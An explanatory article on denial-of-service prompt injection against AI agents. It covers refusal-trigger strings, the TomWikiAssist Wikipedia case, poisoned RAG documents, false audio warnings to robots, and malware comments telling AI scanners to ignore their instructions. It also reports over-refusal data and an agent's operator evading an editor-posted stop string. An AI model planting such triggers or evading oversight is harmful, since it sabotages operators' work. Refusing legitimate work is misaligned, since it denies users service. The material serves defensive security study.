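# Prompt-injection attacks that disable or degrade other AI systems

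## What it means for one program to disable an AI system

A prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model treats as instructions, or reacts to, against the wishes of its user. The best-known injections steal data or turn a model to an attacker's purposes. Others stop the system from doing its job. The model may decline a harmless task, reason for many times longer than the task needs, or repeat a useless step, running up a bill until someone notices. Security engineers call this denial of service, meaning an attack that makes a system unavailable, or too slow or costly to use, without needing to steal or alter anything. A person may have written the harmful text, but another program, sometimes itself an AI, often delivers it.

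### How an agent works

On its own, a language model only predicts the next token in a sequence. Tokens are units of text, often parts of words. Each new token joins the sequence, and the model predicts again. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes this process step by step. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading inputs, calling tools and acting on the results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that people check on such a system far less often than it acts. An agent that gets stuck can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

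Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the folder it is working in and, last, the user's request. The model processes the prompt and outputs a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt. The model then processes the whole prompt again, including the README, and outputs its next step. This repeats until the model outputs an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user.

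A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. In this loop the context keeps growing, because every tool result stays in it and the model processes that result again on each later pass. Every model has a maximum context length. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exceed this limit, and Codex guards against this by replacing a long history with a shorter substitute.

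### Instructions and data in one stream

Anybody with access to the project could have written the README in that example, and it went into the same prompt as the user's request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that a conventional program has separate interfaces for different kinds of input, whereas an agent holds everything in a single context, with markers between the parts. The developer's and user's prompts deserve trust and the tool results do not, but the model works from all of them together. Codex labels each item with a role, and the roles have an order of priority. The model has learned a tendency to give some labels more weight than others, but nothing in the model enforces this as a rule.

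In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. Prompt injection is harder to fix because a language model has no such separation to enforce; it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure "instruction boundary collapse" and also treat it as a weakness that designers may have to accept.

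In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, typing into the ordinary interface. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in a web page, file, tool result or message that the model reads while working for somebody else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of the indirect kind in 2023. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, where one applicant hides a line in the file ordering the model to approve it. The recruiter may never see the line. Someone who wants to stop another person's agent will normally need an indirect injection, though a hostile customer can also attack a shared service directly.

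Agents are more exposed than chatbots because most of their work is reading other people's text. They also cannot simply discard a suspicious document because, according to *PIPETTE* (2026), they have to ignore the injected string and still use the good data around it. *PIPETTE* also describes how one contaminated tool result carries over into every later context, so a payload (the harmful text) that enters at the third step is normally still there at the thirtieth.

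However, injections often fail. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks on an agent running on GPT-4, now an old model, succeeded about a quarter of the time. Those tests used injected instructions, but a payload meant to disable an agent need not contain any. A passage that merely resembles a dangerous request can trigger a refusal, and a hard enough puzzle can trigger very long reasoning. Training a model to ignore instructions it finds in documents does not obviously help against either.

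### Availability, theft and hijacking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on generative AI largely by the attacker's goal. A privacy compromise obtains information the attacker has no right to. An integrity violation makes the system produce output that serves the attacker. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to the system. Availability is a separate security property, so a system can lose it without leaking secrets or corrupting stored records.

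Text hidden in the same place in the recruiter's CV could exploit the same weakness to carry out any of these attacks. Suppose the agent can open all the applications and send email. If the text makes the agent email the other applicants' details to an outside address, it is a privacy attack. If it makes the agent raise the applicant's own score, it is an integrity attack, of the kind usually called hijacking. If it makes the agent give up, so that nobody in the batch gets a score, it is an availability attack.

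Theft, hijacking and sabotage require different things from the agent, however. A thief needs an agent with access to something valuable and a channel for sending it out. A hijacker needs the agent to carry out one particular action properly. A saboteur can use any failure, and agents can fail in many ways. David C advises designers to limit what a model can do while it handles text from outsiders. This helps against theft and hijacking, but an agent with no permissions at all can still refuse its work or keep reasoning indefinitely.

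NIST lists several techniques for attacking availability that researchers have demonstrated. Injected text can instruct the model to do a slow background task before it answers, or tell it that a tool such as web search is off limits. It can also corrupt the output, for instance by making the model replace letters with lookalike characters that break the program receiving the output, or emit an end marker that leaves the reply empty. Integrity and availability attacks overlap. Falsely telling a model that it may not search alters its behaviour, which sounds like an integrity problem, but it also reduces availability because the user loses a function of the system.

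Researchers were late to study prompt injection attacks on availability. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025 and counted 30 on attacks against integrity, 4 on confidentiality and 2 on availability. Both availability papers concerned the model's reasoning. Much of the work on disabling agents dates from 2026.

### Four kinds of attacking program

The simplest attacking program is malware whose author has added text meant for the AI scanner that will inspect it. The scanner reads the text when it inspects the file, so the attacker doesn't need AI.

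A malicious tool or skill comes closer to a case of one program disabling an AI system. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with code, that extends what an agent can do. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) stresses that MCP brings material from outside tools into the model's context by design. A tool can do harm without running. Xu and colleagues describe attackers who poison a tool's documentation, which agents rely on when they choose which tool to call.

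The attack can also come from a compromised agent, which is an ordinary agent that has read a payload and now passes it on. NIST gives the example of a malicious email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in its user's contacts. Whoever planted the first message wrote the text, or at least its pattern, even though later copies come from machines that person never touched.

The last kind is an autonomous AI that picks targets and plants harmful text itself, against the wishes of its victim and perhaps its own operator. Hackerbot-claw, an AI-driven account that attacks open-source software projects, may be an example.

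People often call all of these "rogue AI", but strictly the term means an AI that acts against the people who run it, which fits few of them. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, introduces its "Rogue Agents" entry with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* extends that entry to compromised agents. Malware and malicious tools are not rogue in the strict sense, because they do what their makers built them to do. A compromised agent departs from its user's purposes, but at someone else's direction. Even an autonomous AI that attacks strangers is not rogue if its operator told it to. Whether a given case meets the strict definition therefore depends on evidence about the operator, which outsiders often lack.

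### What the victim can lose

An attack can disable an AI system by making it refuse or return an empty reply, which leaves the user without an answer. It can also slow the system down. *OTora* (2026), a framework for testing agents, studies attacks that leave the final answer correct but inflate the agent's reasoning and tool use until it exceeds its time or cost limits. A test that checks only the final answer would miss this. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) warns that very long outputs can also make a model inaccessible to other users or tasks.

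An attack that consumes tokens also costs the operator money, because providers commonly bill by the token. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes a "denial of wallet" scenario, in which an attacker runs up charges on a pay-per-use service until the cost is unsustainable. Practitioners have grown more worried about this. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

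Many services also cap how much a customer may use, so a wasteful task can exhaust the quota needed for the rest of the day's work. NIST mentions banning users as one response to apparently malicious prompts. If a provider mistakes planted text for the account holder's own request, it could ban the victim.

Quality of work is harder to see and measure. An agent that has lost its search tool may keep writing from memory and produce work that looks finished. An agent whose context has filled with junk may have to continue from a shortened history that omits a detail the task needed.

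### A flood of traffic and a single document

In an ordinary network denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so much traffic, or so many requests, that the target cannot serve its real visitors. In a distributed attack (DDoS), the traffic comes from many machines at once. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters such traffic for its customers, stopped more than 8,200 DDoS attacks an hour in the third quarter of 2026. The largest attacks need enormous resources. In the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare estimated that the Aisuru network had between one and four million infected machines, and the network's attacks peaked at 29.7 terabits per second. But 98% of the attacks Cloudflare found in the 2026 quarter were below one gigabit per second, which is still more than enough to overwhelm a server or website.

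An attack can also succeed without filling the target's connection. Firewalls can run out of processing capacity first, as Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) explains, and some attacks on applications send modest requests that trigger disproportionately heavy work on the server. Attacks on agents most resemble these application attacks, except that the attacker need not send the victim any traffic. The victim's own agent fetches a document from a web page or shared folder, and the work that follows uses the victim's resources. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, showed that a single poisoned document can saturate a safety checker that several agents share, leaving too little capacity for the others. Without a shared component like this, the damage from one document will often be limited to the task that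 read it.

The amplification factor measures how much such an attack inflates the work. It is the tokens, time or cost under attack divided by the same quantity without the attack:

amplification factor = quantity under attack ÷ quantity without attack

Suppose the README job starts with a 5,000-token prompt and each tool result adds 1,000 tokens. A normal run takes five passes, so the model reads 5,000 tokens, then 6,000, and so on up to 9,000, for a total of 35,000, not counting the tokens it writes. If a line in the README keeps the agent rechecking the same file, and the run takes fifty passes, the last prompt is 54,000 tokens long and the total rises to 1,475,000. The amplification factor is 1,475,000 ÷ 35,000, or about 42, although the number of passes rose only tenfold, because each extra pass rereads everything before it. At an assumed price of two dollars per million tokens, the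 cost of the job rises from 7 cents to $2.95. The increase is trivial for a single run but serious for a company that runs the job thousands of times a day.

The result depends heavily on what one counts. Providers can reuse stored computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. Bolin explains that this keeps the model's work from growing with the square of the conversation's length. If we count only text that is new to the model, the normal run has 9,000 tokens and the attacked run has 54,000, a factor of 6 for the same attack. A published factor therefore means little unless we know what quantity it measures and which normal run was the baseline.

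The measure does not work for refusals. If the README makes the agent give up on its second pass, the model has read 11,000 tokens, and the factor is about 0.3. That factor implies that the attack saved the user money, even though the agent did not add the diagram to the README. For refusals, the share of tasks that fail is the figure to use.

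## Making a model refuse its legitimate work

A refusal is a decision by a model or its provider, on safety or policy grounds, not to continue with a request. An attacker only has to make harmless work look dangerous to cause one.

### Two routes to a refusal

Sometimes the model itself writes an ordinary reply saying that it cannot help, and the software that receives the reply may have no simple way to tell it from an answer. Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces many mistaken refusals to this training. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, which the model learns to associate with refusing. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they rejected were closer to these learned triggers than the harmless requests they answered.

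Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeConstellations* that models also keep refusing harmless tasks, such as translating a passage or judging its tone, when the passage contains harmful content. An attacker can therefore trigger a refusal by putting such content in a document, without changing the user's request.

The other route is through a safety classifier, a separate program that monitors a model's input or output and can cut a response off. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* describes how this works for its model, Claude. The customer's application receives the reply piece by piece as Claude generates it. If a classifier detects a policy violation, the text stops, perhaps after a word or two, and the application receives a code that marks a refusal. The service still reports the request as a success, so an operator who watches only for errors will miss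 the refusal.

This matters most when the agent's job is to check something. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* considers an AI auditor whose model chooses which tools to run and in what order. If a refusal stops the model before it chooses, no tool runs and the auditor collects no evidence. Unless the surrounding software treats the stop as a fault, the record can look as if the audit finished normally.

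### Why one trigger keeps causing refusals

As with Codex, the application sends the model the whole conversation history at every step. Suppose a recruiter's agent is working through forty CVs, and the eleventh contains a passage that sets off the classifier.

1. The agent opens the eleventh CV, and the application adds its text to the conversation history.
2. When the application asks for the next step, the classifier flags the passage, and the service cuts the response off.
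3. The recruiter types "carry on". The application adds those words to the history and sends everything again, including the eleventh CV, so the classifier flags the same passage.
4. The recruiter asks for the twelfth CV instead. That request is harmless, but the eleventh CV is still in the history, and the result is another refusal.

The refusals stop only when somebody removes the passage. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the history, and warns that continuing without a reset will lead to more refusals. Clearing the whole history is simple, but the agent in this example would also lose its notes on the first ten candidates. The problem is worse for an agent that saves its history and reloads it at the next run, because restarting it brings the trigger back.

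Refusals by the model itself are less predictable. The model may answer on a second attempt because its output varies between runs, but the passage that triggered the refusal remains in the context and can trigger another.

### Anthropic's test string

Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that triggered a refusal every time, so that developers could check that their applications handle refusals without writing a request that really broke the rules. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* offered the string for this purpose. *The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post by an AI agent that the string had halted, compares the string to the EICAR file, which is harmless but which antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check their scanner is on.

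The string worked wherever it appeared in Claude's input, unlike a private test switch. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, credits Austin Parker with the original post about this and lists places where an attacker could leave the string, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and shared chats. If a service used Claude to check its customers' conversations for rule-breaking, a customer could also stop the check by putting the string in their own conversation.

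By mid-February 2026 the trick was circulating widely, according to *of agents and refusals* (2026). Aphyr, a blogger who had been receiving a lot of AI-generated spam, added the string to every page of his site. When he asked Claude about a page, the service paused the chat and showed a notice from its safety filters. The method didn't always work, because Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, and in his tests the string worked only in certain kinds of formatting. A reader asked whether it would also keep Claude away from a collection of code, and he thought it would.

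The Hades malware carries text meant to make AI scanners refuse to scan it. Some defenders plant "context bombs", short texts that make an intruding AI agent refuse to continue.

### The agent that stopped at its Wikipedia talk page

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteer editors flagged the writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the account replied that it was an agent built on Claude. An editor then posted Anthropic's test string on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other public messages. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest independent account of the incident.

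*The Refusal String Attack* describes the same event from the operator's side. The agent ran on a schedule and fetched its talk page as part of the job. Each time, the string entered its context and the session ended, with no error message to distinguish this from a timeout or a bug. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested the agent had misbehaved. The operator removed the Wikipedia task, but the fault persisted, presumably because earlier runs had left the string in the saved history. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the history and added a filter that replaces the string before it reaches the model.

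Less than a week after the block, the agent was answering questions on its talk page when an editor posted the string again, this time with no effect. The Wikipedian reports that the editor searched the public history of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), the agent later described ways to get around the string in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

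The accounts differ on whether the switch worked. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) says that it failed, which fits only the second attempt. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, says that an editor posted the string twice with no effect on the agent's responses, and does not mention an outage. An agent's blog is weak evidence, and Gizmodo notes that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the episode. The first outage is still credible because the agent's silence and the later change to its code both support it. The figure of twelve hours comes only from the agent's blog.

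Anthropic wrote the string, a human volunteer posted it, and the agent fetched it, so no AI attacked another AI here. The volunteer was trying to protect Wikipedia from an account that broke its rules.

Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had changed its service so that the string no longer has this effect, and Anthropic's current instructions no longer include it. The change removed a trigger that worked every time, so an attacker now has to find wording that a safeguard will wrongly flag as dangerous. Classifiers still cut off text they flag as dangerous, and the refusals still continue until someone removes that text.

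### Text that safeguards mistake for danger

Researchers had been looking for such wording well before the test string became notorious. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) looked for short snippets that would make a safeguard block harmless requests. Most attackers instead want a safeguard to miss harmful ones.

In their main scenario, the attacker inserts a snippet into the template that a victim's software wraps around every request. A search program creates the snippet by starting from an openly harmful request and swapping and deleting tokens over many rounds. It keeps versions that are shorter and look less harmful but still trigger the safeguard. The researchers then attached the resulting snippets to general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and other ordinary prompts that the search had not used.

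Snippets of about 30 characters, designed with full access to the safeguard's internals, made Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, block more than 97% of harmless prompts. The success rate was lower on long prompts and when the snippet was inserted at a random point in the prompt, where it was 83.5% in one test. Llama Guard also became easier to exploit with each version, and the success rate was about 20% higher on the third than on the first.

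Without that access, the attacks worked much less often. Snippets found by trial and error against GPT-4o, then a leading model, blocked at most 15.5% of prompts, and snippets tuned on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to meaningless snippets, but they did not test this. They also tried poisoning the training data. With twenty poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of prompts that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence, while GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

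Two existing defences made the attack less effective, but with them the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of the harmful prompts it was meant to stop and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. The attack is hard to set up, however, because the attacker must first get into the victim's settings through a software flaw or a phishing message. An attacker with that access could do other damage, although a rise in refusals is less noticeable than a crash.

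Other attacks don't require breaking into the system. Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context before it answers. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted "blocker documents" in such collections. One part of each document repeats the expected question so that the search finds it, and the other part is meant to make the model refuse. The search retrieved the right blocker more than 97% of the time, and never retrieved one for unrelated questions.

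Li, Wang and colleagues (*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, 2026) tested this and other older attacks on nine models. On one set of questions, the method of Shafran and colleagues succeeded 63.7% of the time on the small Llama 3 8B and 21.5% on GPT-5.2. Another attack, which plants an openly dangerous request in the document, succeeded 74.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 5.6% on GPT-5.2. A third, which puts an order to refuse inside a safety warning, succeeded up to 99% of the time on one set of questions, but a filter that screened new documents for injected instructions cut this to about 7% or less.

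In their own attack, TabooRAG, an attacking model (GPT-5.2 by default) writes a document that presents the subject of the question as off limits but contains no instructions. If the question asks who somebody is, the document might resemble a court record that forbids disclosing the person's identity. The attacking model tests each draft on a stand-in system and revises it until the stand-in refuses, which takes about nine model calls per document. After the same filter, the attack succeeded 62.1% of the time on average across the nine models and three sets of questions, compared with an average of 37.1% for the best older attack in each setting.

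GPT-5.2 had resisted most of the older methods, but without the filter, TabooRAG made it refuse 68.5% to 94.5% of questions, depending on the set. Documents tuned only on Llama 3 8B made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of questions in one set. Li and colleagues think the attack transfers because developers train their models to refuse similar categories of request, so a false warning that works on one model tends to work on others. Asking GPT-5.2 to double-check its refusals barely helped, because the planted document gave it a plausible reason to refuse.

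These figures come from laboratory systems, and the attacker must guess what people will ask, because each question needs its own planted document. The researchers also counted any failure to answer as a successful attack, including replies saying that the model could not answer. Even so, a fairly clear trend has emerged since 2024, with newer models better at ignoring gibberish and planted orders but still vulnerable to text that gives a believable reason for caution. Attackers may not need to cause a visible refusal. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies planted documents that produce fluent answers with no useful content.

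### Robots that stop for a false warning

A believable warning can be as short as one word. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, examined robots that take spoken input. Software transcribes the speech, and a language model uses the transcript and a camera image to choose the robot's next action. Anyone who can play a sound near the robot, for example through a cheap speaker hidden behind a shelf, can therefore put text into the model's context.

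The experiment simulated a household robot. At each decision, the model received a realistic picture of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a bottle, and the audio transcript. It then chose one of 25 actions, including stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The researchers inserted one of 15 ordinary safety phrases into the transcript. The phrases were in English or Chinese, at most five tokens long, and not tuned to any model. Some were commands to stop and others reported a hazard.

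The four models were Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each ran under seven versions of the robot's standing instructions. The baseline version treated audio as trustworthy. The other six were meant to limit the attack, for example by telling the model to distrust all audio, to obey only a registered voice, to wait for several warnings within a few seconds, or to compare the warning with the camera image.

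Steinberg and Gal also varied how the operator's words reached the model. In one arrangement, the operator and everyone else in the room shared a single audio transcript. In another, the transcript labelled each speaker as verified or unknown. In the third, the operator's instructions arrived as text through a separate channel, and only the surrounding speech came in as audio. The false warning stopped the robot in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials with the separate channel and in 4.9% to 14% with the two audio arrangements, averaged over all phrases and all seven sets of instructions.

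Those averages include weak phrases and strong defences. With only the five most effective phrases, the baseline robots stopped in 67.6% of trials on average. Firm commands to stop worked far better than most reports of hazards, partly because the model could check some hazards against the picture. A claim that the motor was overheating, which the model could not check this way, worked better than a claim about a spill on the floor.

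Telling the models to distrust audio reduced the average to 11.7%. However, a robot can also waste time without stopping, by raising false alarms or repeatedly acknowledging the warning. Steinberg and Gal counted all such responses as disruption. The table shows the results for the five strongest phrases.

| Model | Stopped, baseline | Disrupted, baseline | Stopped, told to distrust audio | Disrupted, told to distrust audio |
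|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 77% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 96% | 10% | 98% |

Instead of stopping, Qwen mostly replied that it had noted the warning and would carry on with its task, but the reply used up the turn in which it should have acted. The 98% figure overstates the attack's effect, because Qwen under those instructions often did this without any attack. Subtracting that baseline rate leaves an increase of 31.5 percentage points.

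Combining different warnings was more effective than repeating one. Three different phrases stopped Gemini in 98.3% of trials, compared with 80% for one phrase played three times and 74.2% for one phrase played once. Repeating a phrase made it less effective against Qwen than playing it once. In their written reasoning, the models often treated two different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, which would be sensible if the warnings came from different sources.

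Here too, conversation history made the attack more effective. Baseline Qwen stopped in 87% of the attacked turns in four-turn conversations, compared with 28.2% for isolated decisions. Steinberg and Gal think that a model's earlier reasoning about danger primes it to stop again.

When instructed to distrust audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6%. True and false reports of danger can be worded identically, so a model with only the transcript cannot tell them apart. Every tested instruction that made the attack less effective also suppressed the response to real hazards. Response rates were low to begin with, though. Averaged over all conditions, even the most effective description of a hazard stopped the robot in only 10.9% of trials.

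The study involved no physical robots, and an attacker close enough to play a recording could often just block a robot's path or unplug it. Steinberg and Gal consider a remote attack more dangerous, because someone who broke into an online transcription service could insert warnings for a whole fleet of robots at once.

### Are more cautious models easier to stop?

There is good evidence that tightening a safeguard makes false alarms more common. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), most models refuse more harmless requests as they get better at refusing harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites a defence that cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to 5.46%, but the model then refused 75.96% of harmless requests in a test for wrongful refusals. An attacker could plant any harmless text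 that a safeguard wrongly blocks to make the model refuse legitimate work.

Caution is only part of the explanation. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen with the internal features responsible for refusals removed. False warnings stopped it in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. The modified version also behaved disruptively in 65% to 95% of trials with no attack. This was a single model, but the result suggests that its weakness came from a general tendency to act on what people say, which a useful robot needs. GPT-5.2's results are consistent with this, since it ignored crude attacks that had stopped weaker models but succumbed to better-written ones.

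The companies have reason to accept false alarms, because a mistaken refusal usually causes a delay or a failed task, while help with a serious cyberattack could do irreversible damage. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed questions about hacking, biology and some other subjects to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger them at first. It attributes the strictness to Fable 5's hacking abilities, which without safeguards would match those of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

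Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions (Toohey, 2026, *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*). This is reassuring about ordinary use but is little evidence of how the classifiers perform under attack. A filter that makes a mistake once in a thousand ordinary sessions could still fail every time an attacker supplies the text, because the attacker can search in advance for text that triggers the mistake and plant it where the agent will read it.

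Models' caution also hinders defenders more than attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that when people defending computer networks asked for help, models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing systems and 34.3% of those for help with analysing malware. Models also refused more often when users explained that they had permission. Attackers can avoid these refusals by using models without safeguards. A defender's agent has to read hostile material all day, which makes it an easy target for planted text.

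Making models less cautious in general would be a poor response to this. In the robot study, it would mean ignoring a person who shouts because their hand is caught, in order to save some working time. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before the words reach the model, so the robot can still obey real warnings. For text, much of the harm comes from what happens after the refusal. If the software can set aside the offending document or retry on another model, one bad CV need not stop the recruiter from screening the other thirty-nine.

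## Malware that stops AI scanners from reading it

Attackers write many of the files that malware scanners inspect. Some of these files are packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Almost anyone can publish a package, and installing or using one can run its author's code, so many development teams have a language model check a suspicious package before they trust it.

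### How a model screens a package

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes how AI malware scanners usually work. The scanning software sends a model a prompt that gives it the role of malware analyst and asks whether a file is dangerous, followed by the file itself. Malware authors scramble their code to avoid detection by fixed rules, but a model can often work out what the scrambled code does. Even when it can't, it can flag the scrambling as suspicious.

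The attacker's file therefore enters the context directly after the operator's question. The model also reads parts of the file that never run, such as comments, which are notes programmers leave for human readers. An attacker can put any text in a comment without affecting the malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes analysts who connect a model to their code-analysis tools through MCP, sometimes with permission to run commands. A manipulated model could then do more harm than giving a wrong verdict.

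An attacker who plants text in a file may want a false "clean" verdict, which requires the model to accept the text as true or follow its instructions. If the attacker only wants to prevent a verdict, the text just has to look dangerous enough that the model, or its safety classifier, stops.

### Telling the scanner that a file is safe

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program named Skynet by its creator to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. Check Point Research thought the program looked unfinished. It checked whether it was running in an analyst's test environment, set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor, and read the user's private login key, but it printed the key instead of sending it anywhere. The code also contained a message instructing AI models to forget their earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply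 that they had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and continued the analysis. Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at Check Point, told The Stack that the program was well below the standard of government hackers.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, found an older attempt than Skynet, which Check Point had taken for the first of its kind. FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, opens with a comment stating that the script only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code that does so. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four people or groups. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its reuse is not evidence that it works.

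Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested whether such comments work. In March 2026 the company was investigating customers who were misusing Workers, small programs that run on its network, to relay internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI, in several languages, stating that the code was safe. Cloudflare's researchers then took 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and scattered similar notices through them, varying the number from one to more than 1,000. They asked seven models for a verdict on each version, making 18,400 calls in total. Three of the models were flagship systems and four were cheaper and faster.

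Without any notices, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. Detection fell to 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud. Some models were also more likely to flag scripts with notices in particular languages. Notices in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

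However, file size probably explains much of the difference between those averages. Twenty notices make up a much larger share of a short script than of a long one, and size affected detection far more than the notices did. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without notices. Comparisons within one model are more convincing because they use the same scripts. Twenty notices reduced the detection rate of one of the cheaper models from 90% to 67%. Small numbers of notices had little effect on the best-documented flagship model, and its detection rate rose from 67% to 76% with 1,000 notices.

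In the large files, a few malicious lines sat among thousands of lines of legitimate library code. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts to fit the models' contexts, but the models also missed malicious code that did fit. Attackers have tried padding files deliberately. ESET's *GuardBreaker* mentions an npm package whose author repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times ahead of the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached that code.

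With more than 1,000 notices, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. That may be enough for an attacker who can't get a clean verdict. Cloudflare left malformed replies out of its figures for different shares of notices, so the 99% detection rate covers only the cases in which the scanner got a usable answer.

### The Hades wave

Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that spreads by itself. It steals programmers' passwords and access keys and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages those programmers maintain. It first appeared in September 2025, and Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* attributes the early attacks to a group called TeamPCP. On 12 May 2026, TeamPCP published the worm's source code and offered a $1,000 prize for the biggest attack built from it. This makes it much harder to tell who carried out the later attacks,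 including the Hades wave in June, and who wrote the text used in them against AI scanners.

The name comes from a phrase about Hades that the malware attached to the stolen data. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports that in the first packages, a hidden file ran whenever the victim's computer started Python, even if nobody used the package. The file downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run scrambled code that searched the computer for keys to GitHub, the package registries, cloud services and AI coding tools. In later packages, the attackers hid the attack's starting point in compiled code, which package reviewers often don't examine.

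StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, reports that the malware then encrypted the stolen keys and uploaded them to a new public GitHub repository. If a key allowed publishing, the malware used it to release infected versions of the victim's own packages. It also planted instructions for 14 AI coding tools, so that opening the project in any of them would run the malware again. If the victim cancelled a stolen GitHub key, a background program deleted the victim's files, which gave victims a reason to hesitate before cutting off the attackers.

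The first Hades attack on PyPI involved 37 infected files across 19 packages. Socket then found another 23, including versions of genuine biology research tools and fake packages with MCP-related names. By then Socket had counted 471 infected files in the wider campaign, 411 of them on npm. That total includes an earlier wave called Miasma, so it doesn't show how many files contained text aimed at AI scanners.

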